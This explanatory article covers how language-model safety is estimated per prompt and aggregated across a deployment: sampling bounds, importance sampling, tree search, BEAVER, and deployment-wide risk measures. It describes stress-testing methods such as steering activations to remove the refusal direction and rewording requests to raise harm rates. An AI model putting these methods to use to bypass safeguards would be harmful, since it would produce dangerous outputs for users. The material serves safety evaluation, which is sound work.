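# From the risk of a single prompt to the risk of a whole deployment: how language model safety estimates are aggregated

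## Prompts, harms and the two kinds of risk statement

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a reply. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and as components of other software. Some replies are harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or a confident wrong answer about a medicine, so developers, regulators and outside researchers try to estimate how likely harmful replies are. Some estimates are about a single fixed prompt, such as "this prompt yields a harmful answer with probability below one in a thousand". Others are about a whole service and everyone who uses it.

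An estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about a public chatbot's overall risk, because the chatbot receives new prompts all day. OpenAI reports in *the work now within reach* that its products have more than one billion weekly users. Typical safety test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Even if the one-in-a-thousand figure held for every prompt a service receives, a billion answers could still include about a million harmful ones.

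### Why one prompt can get many answers

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each draw changes the probabilities of later tokens, so a reply that opens with "I" may continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Here" may continue as a recipe. A model can therefore answer the same prompt safely a thousand times and harmfully once. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding).

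In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the same 313 harmful requests to several models many times. They took the requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and did not reword them to get round the models' refusals. With one greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These larger percentages are not per-answer failure rates, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request. But they show that a refusal in a one-answer test is weak evidence that the risk is near zero.

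*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found the same instability with far fewer samples. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 settings each (four temperatures and five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws) and had another model label every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, partly because graphics processors do not always round their sums in the same way. The instability was concentrated where the harm itself is debatable. Among requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. All the models in these two experiments are fairly small and open to download, so the percentages may not carry over to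 the largest commercial systems, although those systems also sample their answers.

### Prompt, judge, per-prompt risk, average risk

A prompt is everything the model has received when it answers: the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and the user's latest message. Asking the same question at the start of a chat and after ten turns therefore produces two different prompts, and their risks can differ.

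The judge decides which answers count as harmful. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, call it a safety oracle and allow it to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Every risk estimate depends on the judge used. Angell and colleagues used one that scores answers on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have defined harm more broadly, so the probability of harm would have been at least as high. Larsen compared two judges that applied the same written criteria, and they agreed on 89.1% of the answers.

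That level of disagreement is tolerable when harmful answers are common but serious when they are rare. If a prompt produces a harmful answer about once in a thousand times, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will raise about ten false alarms for every real harm. A judge can also make the opposite error and miss harmful answers, so a run with no flags may still contain some.

Once the judge is fixed, the per-prompt risk p(x) is the probability that the judge labels an output harmful when the model responds to prompt x. This probability depends on the model and its sampling settings. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same prompt produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Researchers estimate or bound p(x) because computing it exactly would require listing every possible output and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. That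 list is far too long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^640 different sequences of 128 tokens.

To speak about a service one also needs to know how often each prompt turns up. The prompt distribution D gives that frequency for every possible prompt, either in a test set or in actual use. The average risk is the expectation of p(x) over D, that is, the sum over all prompts of frequency times risk:

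R(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x)

The average risk equals the expected share of harmful answers. In an invented service, 99.9% of prompts are ordinary questions, each with a risk of one in a million, and 0.1% are requests for dangerous help, each with a risk of 2%. The average risk is about 21 in a million, and the rare requests account for 20 of those 21. If their share of the traffic doubles to 0.2%, the average risk nearly doubles, even though the model is unchanged. Average risk therefore depends on both the model and the prompts its users send, while p(x) depends only on the model and the single prompt x.

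### Two sources of chance

Whether the next answer from a service is harmful depends on which prompt arrives and on which output the software then samples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources in benchmark scores. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation from sampling different answers to one question prediction noise, and joins them by a standard result, the law of total variance. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the law becomes

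R(1 − R) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

where R is the average risk. The left side is the total variance of a single label, for one random prompt and one random answer. On the right, Var[p(x)] measures how much the risk differs from prompt to prompt, and the other term is what sampling contributes even when the prompt stays fixed.

Two imaginary models show why the split matters. Model A has a risk of one in a thousand on every prompt. Model B always answers harmfully on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The two models have the same average risk and the same total variance, but all of A's variance comes from sampling and all of B's comes from the prompts. A tester who picks one prompt at random and samples it a thousand times learns something about A's risk on all prompts. With B, the tester almost certainly picks a harmless prompt and sees no harmful answers, however many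 samples they take.

Real models have some of both. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million risk on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases, and the worst of these had an estimated risk of 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The worst of 25 paraphrases is not typical, but even a careful bound on the risk of the original wording would have been far too low for this one.

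The split also governs how a tester should spend a budget. Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from D and samples k answers to each. The variance of the estimated average risk is then

Var[p(x)]/n + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(nk)

Raising k shrinks only the part that comes from sampling, so more prompts are needed to reduce the part that comes from the prompts. Repeated sampling is still an advantage, and Wang points out that it is a rare one, because a person cannot forget an earlier attempt at a question and a doctor cannot undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient.

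Wang adds that only prediction noise matters if one cares only about a specific list of questions, as with a driving test whose questions are published. A program that sends a model the same few texts every night is close to this case, unlike an open chatbot. Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when one compares two models on the same questions, but those measurements concern scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They give no reason to expect the same proportion for rare harms, where a few prompts may account for most of the risk.

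### What a clean test supports

Since nobody can compute p(x) directly, the simple approach is to sample n outputs from the prompt and count the harmful ones. The trials must be independent, meaning that each starts afresh from the same prompt and settings and none affects another. Repeating the prompt within one conversation breaks this condition, because each earlier answer becomes part of the next prompt. Reusing a random seed also breaks it, because the trials then produce copies of one answer.

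If the trials are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method for calculating limits on the unknown probability p from such a count. For a confidence level of 95%, their upper bound is the value of p at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a probability of 5%. The lower bound is calculated the same way, using counts as high as the observed one, or higher. Only the upper bound can support a claim of safety. A lower bound above zero shows that the model answers the prompt harmfully at least that often.

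A 95% confidence level means that if testers used the same procedure many times, at least 95% of their upper bounds would be at or above the true risk. This does not imply that a particular bound has a 95% chance of being right. A tester who computes separate 95% bounds for 10,000 prompts can expect up to 500 of them to be too low.

Aligned models often produce no harmful output at all in a test, and for that case the formula is short. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. If the true probability is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

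p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it, in line with regulatory requirements, to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that no trial patient had.

A thousand clean trials therefore support no stronger claim than "below 0.3%" at that confidence level. A prompt with a true risk of 0.3% would produce no harmful outputs in such a test about one time in twenty, and a prompt with a true risk of 0.1% would do so more than a third of the time. A tester needs 2,995 clean trials to support "below one in a thousand" and about three million to support "below one in a million". One harmful output in a thousand trials raises the bound to roughly 0.47%. Carter and Woolson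 warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same warning applies to testing prompts.

Published figures can differ simply because papers use different conventions. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower limits. If n trials produce no harmful outputs, their upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is 0.37% for a thousand trials.

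The same formula can also bound the average risk if each trial draws a new prompt from D and samples one answer to it. Every trial then has probability R(D) of producing harm, so a thousand clean trials support the claim that R(D) is below 0.3%. A thousand clean trials on a single prompt x support the claim that p(x) is below 0.3%. Both tests use a thousand answers and give the same bound, but neither claim implies the other. A test with a hundred prompts and ten answers to each fits neither scheme, because the ten answers to a prompt share its risk and are not ten independent draws from D.

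### The way to a deployment-wide claim

A bound of this sort is hard to turn into a claim about a service for four reasons. First, rare harms become regular when a service is used at scale. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a risk of one in a million, produce about one harmful output a day on average. Second, the prompts that users will write are unknown before release. Third, use changes, so a distribution measured in one month may describe the next month badly. Fourth, some users are hostile and choose prompts because they are likely to produce harm.

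Scale is a problem on its own, without the other obstacles. Jones and colleagues stress that a test can miss failures even when its prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment, because the deployed service handles so many more of them. Nazeri and colleagues do not address any of the four obstacles, because they bound the probability of harm for one fixed prompt at a time. They list distributions of prompts as future work.

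## What a bound for one prompt establishes

With ordinary sampling, a tester needs about three million clean answers to support a bound of one in a million for a single prompt. Several research groups have looked for ways to learn more from fewer answers. Importance sampling estimates the per-prompt risk. A tree search by Nazeri and colleagues gives a lower bound, and a program called BEAVER gives both a lower and an upper bound. Of these results, only BEAVER's upper bound can support a claim that a prompt is safe, and that claim applies only to one judge and one set of sampling settings.

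### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues alter the model so that it often answers harmfully, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and the altered version the proposal.

Angell and colleagues build the proposal with activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text) but not its trained weights. They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. When they remove part of the activations along this direction, the model refuses less. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can blend the next-token probabilities of the original and steered models, or use the steered model to generate only the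 first tokens and the original to generate the rest.

Let m(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 if not. From k answers sampled from the proposal, the estimate of the risk is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · m(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The ratio m/q is the answer's weight. If the proposal gives a harmful answer a hundred times as often as the original does, each appearance counts for one hundredth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true risk. The reason is that q cancels:

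Σ q(y) · h(y) · m(y)/q(y) = Σ m(y) · h(y) = p(x)

The cancellation works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Mixing some of the original model into the proposal guarantees this.

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models. The two estimates agreed closely in most cases. Importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate risks near one in ten thousand. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it saved the most samples where the fault was rarest.

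However, brute force with 10,000 samples cannot check an estimate of one in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the smallest non-zero reference value in that comparison was one in ten thousand. They also explain that accuracy at that level does not guarantee accuracy at smaller probabilities, because an unbiased estimate can be too low nearly every time if it is occasionally far too high.

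Suppose a model complies bluntly with a harmful request with probability one in a million, and complies after a long disclaimer with probability nine in a million, so the true risk is ten in a million. The proposal complies bluntly half the time but gives the disclaimer version only once in 10,000 answers. A run of 1,000 samples contains about 500 blunt answers, which together contribute one in a million to the estimate. Averaged over all possible runs, the estimate equals the true risk, but about 90% of runs contain no disclaimer answer and return a tenth of the true risk. Most of the others contain one, which has a very large weight, and return about nine times the true risk.

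Yang and colleagues call this fault under-coverage. In their formula, the variance of the estimate is

(p²/k) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where p is the true risk, k the number of samples and r the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two models divide their harmful answers among the possible ones. Stronger steering raises r and shrinks the left-hand term in the bracket, but it can inflate χ². In the invented example the left-hand term is about 1 and the other about 8,100.

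The tester has no reliable way to notice, because in nine runs out of ten every harmful sample has the same small weight, as it would with a good proposal. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot show that the proposal covers harmful answers nobody has seen. Their method trains the proposal by changing the model's parameters and penalises drift from the original model. They tested it on events with independently computed probabilities, down to one in a billion. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in the output. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is useful for finding the order of magnitude, but real harm lacks the convenient training signal that a single token provides.

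In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. Over five runs, the average estimate was 31% too low for disinformation and 44% too low for hate speech. For illegal goods it was more than twice the reference value. That reference value, 0.25%, is based on about 25 harmful answers in 10,000, so it is uncertain by roughly a fifth. Liu and colleagues' alternative samples only from the original model. At intervals it groups the unfinished answers, copies those in rare but promising groups and thins out the rest, adjusting their weights so that the total probability stays the same. Its errors on the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. Errors of this size matter little for judging whether a risk is nearer one in a hundred or one in a million.

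Importance sampling supplies a lower bound with almost no extra work. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true risk at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above the true risk. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound, however poor the proposal. No similar rule gives an upper bound. In the example above, multiplying the estimate by nine would still leave it too low in 90% of runs, and a proposal that neglected a more important route would need an even larger factor.

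### Adding up harmful answers

Every answer a model can give is a path through a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose an invented model has only seven possible answers to a harmful request:

| Answer | Probability | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry." | 0.85 | harmless |
| "Sorry, but no." | 0.04 | harmless |
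| "Sorry, but" + instructions | 0.01 | harmful |
| "Sure," + instructions | 0.06 | harmful |
| "Sure," + a joke | 0.01 | harmless |
| "Well, no." | 0.02 | harmless |
| "Well," + instructions | 0.01 | harmful |

The true risk is 0.08. Someone who has found only the most likely harmful answer knows that the risk is at least 0.06, and finding another raises this lower bound to 0.07. The sum can never exceed 0.08, because each harmful answer is counted once and all the probabilities are positive. The bound has no confidence level because it is a sum of known probabilities, not an estimate from random samples.

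Nazeri and colleagues apply this to real models. They assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows it. When the judge flags an unfinished answer, their program adds that answer's probability to the bound and stops exploring it, because the probability already covers every continuation. The program chooses which unfinished answer to explore next by scoring each one on its probability and on how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful example answers. Bad scores make the search less efficient but don't invalidate the bound.

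The search had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. On a question about explosives put to Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer, while the search proved a risk of at least 2 in 100 trillion (2 × 10⁻¹⁴). On a similar question to the small model Llama-3.2-3B, it proved a risk of at least 4 in ten million. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because a thousand tokens covered only about a dozen full answers from Phi-4, and a dozen answers will usually miss any harm rarer than several per cent. The search also found a rare opening token that was consistently among the ten most likely and led the model into harmful answers. This is more useful in practice, because a developer can train against such a finding.

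The bounds can also be very loose. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about robbery at temperature 1.0, 8.6% of ordinary samples were harmful, but the search proved only that the risk was at least 4 in a billion. On a question about breaking into a wireless network, 10% of samples were harmful and the proven bound was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A harmful answer can be worded in an astronomical number of ways, each with a tiny probability, and the search had added up only a few of them. Sampling gives better bounds where harm is common. For these two prompts, the Clopper–Pearson method gave 95% lower bounds of 2.4% and 2.7% from the ordinary samples, at least millions of times higher than the bounds from the search.

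A risk of exactly 10⁻¹⁴ would be negligible. A service that received the same prompt a billion times a day would give a harmful answer about once every 270 years. But a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ is also compatible with a risk of 10%. The bound shows that harm is possible, but it does not support any claim that the risk is below a given level, such as one in a thousand.

Testing more prompts does not help with this. If L(x) is a lower bound on the risk of each prompt x, then

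Σ D(x) · L(x) ≤ R(D)

so the average of the lower bounds is a lower bound on the average risk. A thousand prompts with lower bounds near one in a billion give an average near one in a billion, and the average risk may still be 10%. A longer search can raise the figure and so refute stronger claims of safety, but it cannot establish one. Upper bounds do average into an upper bound, as long as every prompt in the sum has one.

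### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound requires tracking the harmless answers too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this. It stores the answers explored so far in a token trie, a tree in which answers with the same beginning share a path. The ends of the paths are called leaves, and together they form the frontier. Each leaf is either a complete answer that the judge has found harmless or harmful, or a text that is still unresolved.

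At every step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf's text is complete, the judge labels it. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model on it once (a forward pass) to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and adds the resulting texts as new leaves. The probabilities of all leaves add up to 1, so the risk is at least the total probability of the harmful leaves, and at most that total plus the probability of the unresolved leaves.

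Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds the other way round. Their P is the probability that an answer satisfies the rule, so the risk of harm is 1 − P. Their lower bound on P becomes the upper bound on harm:

1 − P_UB ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 − P_LB

The invented model with seven answers shows the procedure. To keep the example short, the last words of an answer include its end marker.

| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Probability | Action | Bounds on harm |
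|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | forward pass | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.90 | forward pass | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry." | 0.85 | judge: harmless | 0 to 0.15 |
| 4 | "Sure" | 0.07 | forward pass | 0 to 0.15 |
| 5 | "Sure," + instructions | 0.06 | judge: harmful | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| 6 | "Sorry, but" | 0.05 | forward pass | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| 7 | "Sorry, but no." | 0.04 | judge: harmless | 0.06 to 0.11 |

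After step 7, three texts remain unresolved, with probabilities 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. A user who set a tolerance of 0.03 stops here, because no unresolved text has a higher probability. The risk lies between 0.06 and 0.11, or in Wadhwa and colleagues' notation, P lies between 0.89 and 0.94. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text but not their total probability, which is 0.05 here and can be much larger in a real model. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that expands one unfinished text per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than this one.

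Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete email addresses without revealing real ones, continue code without introducing a security flaw, and finish sentences without toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, all with system instructions written to push the model into breaking the rule, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The paper calls a prompt risky if its probability of harm is provably above 10%, safe if it is provably 10% or less, and open if neither can be proven. A "safe" prompt could therefore still produce harm up to 10% of the time, which would be a very weak assurance for a public service.

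On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 281 of the 300 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B and one safe. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided. Averaged over the prompts, its lower and upper bounds on the probability of a toxic answer were 68% and 97% for Gemma, and 9% and 32% for Qwen. Wadhwa and colleagues also reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it with BEAVER's budget on 50 of these prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the search proved 6 risky and left 44 undecided, while BEAVER proved 8 risky and 22 safe.

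Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a sampling program did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. The sampling program adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws, which is an inefficient way to use samples. With a Clopper–Pearson test, 29 clean answers are enough to put a risk below 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, that is 928 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of about 540 per prompt on toxicity and 1,140 on code. So for prompts with very little risk, BEAVER's main advantage at this threshold is that its bound is certain.

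Rare harms are hard to bound because the upper bound on harm can never be smaller than the unresolved probability. With Qwen3-4B, each tenfold cut in the tolerance required five to seven times as many forward passes. At a tolerance of one in ten thousand, the unresolved share still averaged 15% on code and 18% on toxicity. It includes unlikely tokens that BEAVER drops to save memory, which made up about 2% on average in the main tests. For answers like these, BEAVER is far from establishing a bound below one in a million. Its bounds are much tighter when a model has few plausible answers. On the email task, the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points for any model, after 26 forward passes or fewer.

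### How much depends on the settings

A bound computed at one temperature may not hold at another. In Nazeri and colleagues' test of Llama-3.2-3B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 raised the proven lower bound from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁷. Those figures also assume that the model samples only from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Wadhwa and colleagues verify the full distribution at temperature 1 in their main tests. When they switched Qwen3-4B to greedy decoding in the toxicity test, the number of risky prompts fell from 52 to 31 and none were left undecided. An operator therefore has to verify the model under the settings that the service will use.

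Output length affects the two kinds of bound differently. BEAVER's tests stopped at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 tokens (roughly two dozen English words) for code and toxicity. Nazeri and colleagues stopped at 128 tokens, which is also short for a chatbot's reply. If an answer with a harmful beginning counts as harmful however it continues, allowing longer answers cannot lower the risk. A lower bound proved for 32 tokens then still holds for 500, but an upper bound may not, because harmful text may appear after the 32nd token.

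When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, BEAVER can bound the risk of the answer given a particular chain of reasoning, but the same prompt can lead to many chains. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model for each of ten toxicity prompts. For seven of the prompts, the answer was risky after some chains and safe after others.

The result depends on the judge even when the arithmetic is exact. Most of Nazeri and colleagues' tests used a list of forbidden words, which flags an answer even if it mentions one of them only in a warning. BEAVER's toxicity judge is a classifier with an adjustable cutoff. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising that cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

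Changing the definition of harm after the test can also make an importance-sampling estimate inaccurate. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity in stories written by a small model and reused the old samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was then less than half the reference value, because its proposal distribution had rarely produced the stories that now counted as toxic. A developer that revises its harm policy would need to tune a new proposal and sample again.

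All three methods also need more access than an ordinary user has. Steering and the tree search need a model's internal activations, and BEAVER needs its next-token probabilities. Developers can use the methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on open models, but an outside tester of a closed chatbot can usually use only ordinary sampling.

### The same request in other words

Even with every setting fixed, the result applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues show how little it can reveal about similar prompts. They sampled 10,000 answers per request from Llama-3.1-8B, and 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. This test leaves wide uncertainty even for the original wordings. If a request drew one harmful answer in 10,000, the 95% lower bound on its probability of a harmful answer is about 0.0005% and the upper bound is about 0.05%. For each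 of the 26% of requests that drew none, the upper bound is 0.03%. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

Angell and colleagues' paraphrase test covered 309 requests, with 25 rewordings of each. Rewording a request often changed its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. There is little reason to trust the lower estimate, because a proposal that missed the main route to harm would also produce a very low figure.

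Angell and colleagues avoid that problem with a direct check. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the riskiest paraphrase. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These are again the worst of 25 wordings, but a popular service will receive far more than 25 versions of a common request. Angell and colleagues therefore forecast the risk of unseen requests from many per-prompt estimates, and Wadhwa and colleagues use BEAVER's results on sampled prompts to certify how much of a prompt distribution is risky.

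## The quantities a deployment-wide claim can be about

Someone who has a risk estimate for every prompt must still decide how to combine the estimates. "The risk of the service" may mean the average risk across its prompts, the risk of its worst prompt, or the chance that anything goes wrong on a given day. These numbers can differ by a factor of millions for the same service.

An invented "mixed service" answers 10 million queries a day. Of these, 99.9% are ordinary prompts with a risk of 10⁻⁸ each (one in a hundred million), and 0.1% are sensitive prompts with a risk of 10⁻⁴ each (one in ten thousand). A second invented service, the "even service", has the same traffic and a risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ on every prompt, for comparison. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the prompts of one day.

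| Quantity | Formula | Mixed service | Even service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | Σ D(x) · p(x) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected harmful outputs per day | Σ p(xᵢ) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance of at least one per day | 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)) | 67% | 67% |
| Worst-query risk | max p(xᵢ) | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of prompts with risk above 10⁻⁵ | Pr[p(x) > 10⁻⁵] | 0.1% | 0 |
| Mean risk in the worst tail (CVaR) | mean of p(x) over the riskiest 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

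### Average risk and expected count

The average risk suits a developer checking whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one on the same traffic, because it does not depend on the number of queries. People who deal with the consequences need the expected count, such as a moderation team planning its staffing or a health authority that may want to know how many patients will get dangerous advice. The expected count is the number of queries times the average risk. For the mixed service, it is 1.1 a day, or about 400 a year.

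This multiplication gives the wrong number if the risk was measured on a different kind of traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly sampled answers to about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, to estimate failure rates from which an operator can calculate expected numbers of incidents. But benchmark prompts are much more sensitive than ordinary traffic. A tester who measured the risk of 10⁻⁴ on the mixed service's sensitive prompts and multiplied it by all 10 million queries would predict 1,000 harmful outputs a day instead of 1.1. Broadwater also counts gibberish as a failure, so some of the predicted incidents would be harmless.

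### The chance of at least one

For some harms, the first occurrence matters far more than later ones. Once a model has given out working instructions for a chemical weapon, a second copy may add little. Jones and colleagues therefore define aggregate risk as the probability that n queries with one output each produce at least one example of the behavior. If the outputs are independent, the probability that all of them are harmless is the product of each output's probability of being harmless, and subtracting this product from 1 gives the formula in the table. A government office that deals with weapons would want this figure, as would a developer deciding whether to release a model when a single failure could be catastrophic.

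When each risk is small, the product is close to e^(−expected count). For the mixed service, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − e^(−1.1), or 67%, although none of its prompts yields harm more than once in 10,000 answers. Jones and colleagues also found, in simulated misuse attempts, that the aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query was likely to succeed.

It is easy to confuse this chance with the expected count. For their example of a million queries a day, each with a risk ε of one in a million, Angell and colleagues write in a footnote

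1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1

Here nε, the expected number of harmful outputs per day, is 1, but the expression on the left is the chance of at least one, which is 63%. A chance of 1 would mean at least one harmful output every day, but about 37% of days would have none, 37% would have exactly one and 26% would have two or more. The approximation is good only when the expected count is far below 1. At an expected count of 0.01, for instance, the chance is 0.00995.

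The chance of at least one harmful output also depends on the period. For the mixed service, it rises from 67% over a day to 99.95% over a week. To keep it below 1% over a year, the average risk would have to be under 3 in a trillion, about 40,000 times lower than it is. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need about a trillion answers, all harmless, to support that figure.

### Same average, different tail

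The mixed and even services have the same average risk, but the worst-query risk of the mixed service is about 900 times higher. This matters because hostile users can find a promising prompt and repeat it. Ten thousand attempts with a sensitive prompt have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once on the mixed service, compared with 0.1% for any prompt on the even service. The concentration of risk also makes the mixed service easier to repair. Refusing or rerouting the 0.1% of queries that are sensitive removes 91% of the expected harm, while removing the same share of queries from the even service removes only 0.1%.

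The worst-query risk depends on a single prompt and tends to rise with traffic on a real service, so Jones and colleagues forecast it from smaller tests. The share of prompts whose risk is above a threshold is less erratic. Jones and colleagues call this share the behavior frequency and use it for prompts that produce the behavior routinely, for example more than half the time. Developers care about such prompts because they can reproduce the failure and check whether a fix worked, and because journalists can reproduce it too.

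Even a tiny share of queries above the risk threshold can matter in a large deployment. If a fraction q of queries exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which Angell and colleagues use for unseen prompts. Suppose one query in ten million has a risk above 50%. A service with 10 million queries a day then receives such a query on 63% of days. However, the share can depend heavily on the threshold. For the mixed service, it is 0.1% at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and zero at 10⁻³.

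Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst part of a distribution. In the mixed service, the riskiest 1% of queries consists of all the sensitive ones and nine times as many ordinary ones, so their mean risk is 10⁻⁵. The mean is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 0.1% and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 5%, so a CVaR figure means little unless its author states what fraction of queries it covers.

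*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses CVaR to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. It distinguishes loss, the score of one answer, from risk, which summarizes the losses over a whole population. In one of its examples, an operator requires at least 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score below 0.05. This requirement limits value at risk, the score that a given share of answers stay under, but it doesn't limit how toxic the other 7.5% can be. CVaR averages the losses on those answers, so it suits an operator who worries about the worst-served users.

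However, CVaR adds no information beyond the average risk if it is computed from yes-or-no labels and harm is rare. The worst 1% of answers then includes every harmful one, so CVaR equals the average risk divided by 0.01, which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for both services. To tell the services apart, a tester has to estimate the risk of each prompt by the methods described earlier, or grade the answers by severity.

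In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) graded eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts and measured each model's tail risk by averaging the scores of its worst 5% of answers. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results show a much smaller effect. They highlight Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have average scores of 0.45 and 0.46 and tail scores of 3.78 and 3.50. Ranking all eleven models by average gives the same order as ranking them by tail, except that these two swap places. All 901 prompts were sensitive, so the comparison doesn't show how far average and tail risk diverge in ordinary traffic. They also caution that their scores are not calibrated probabilities of harm.

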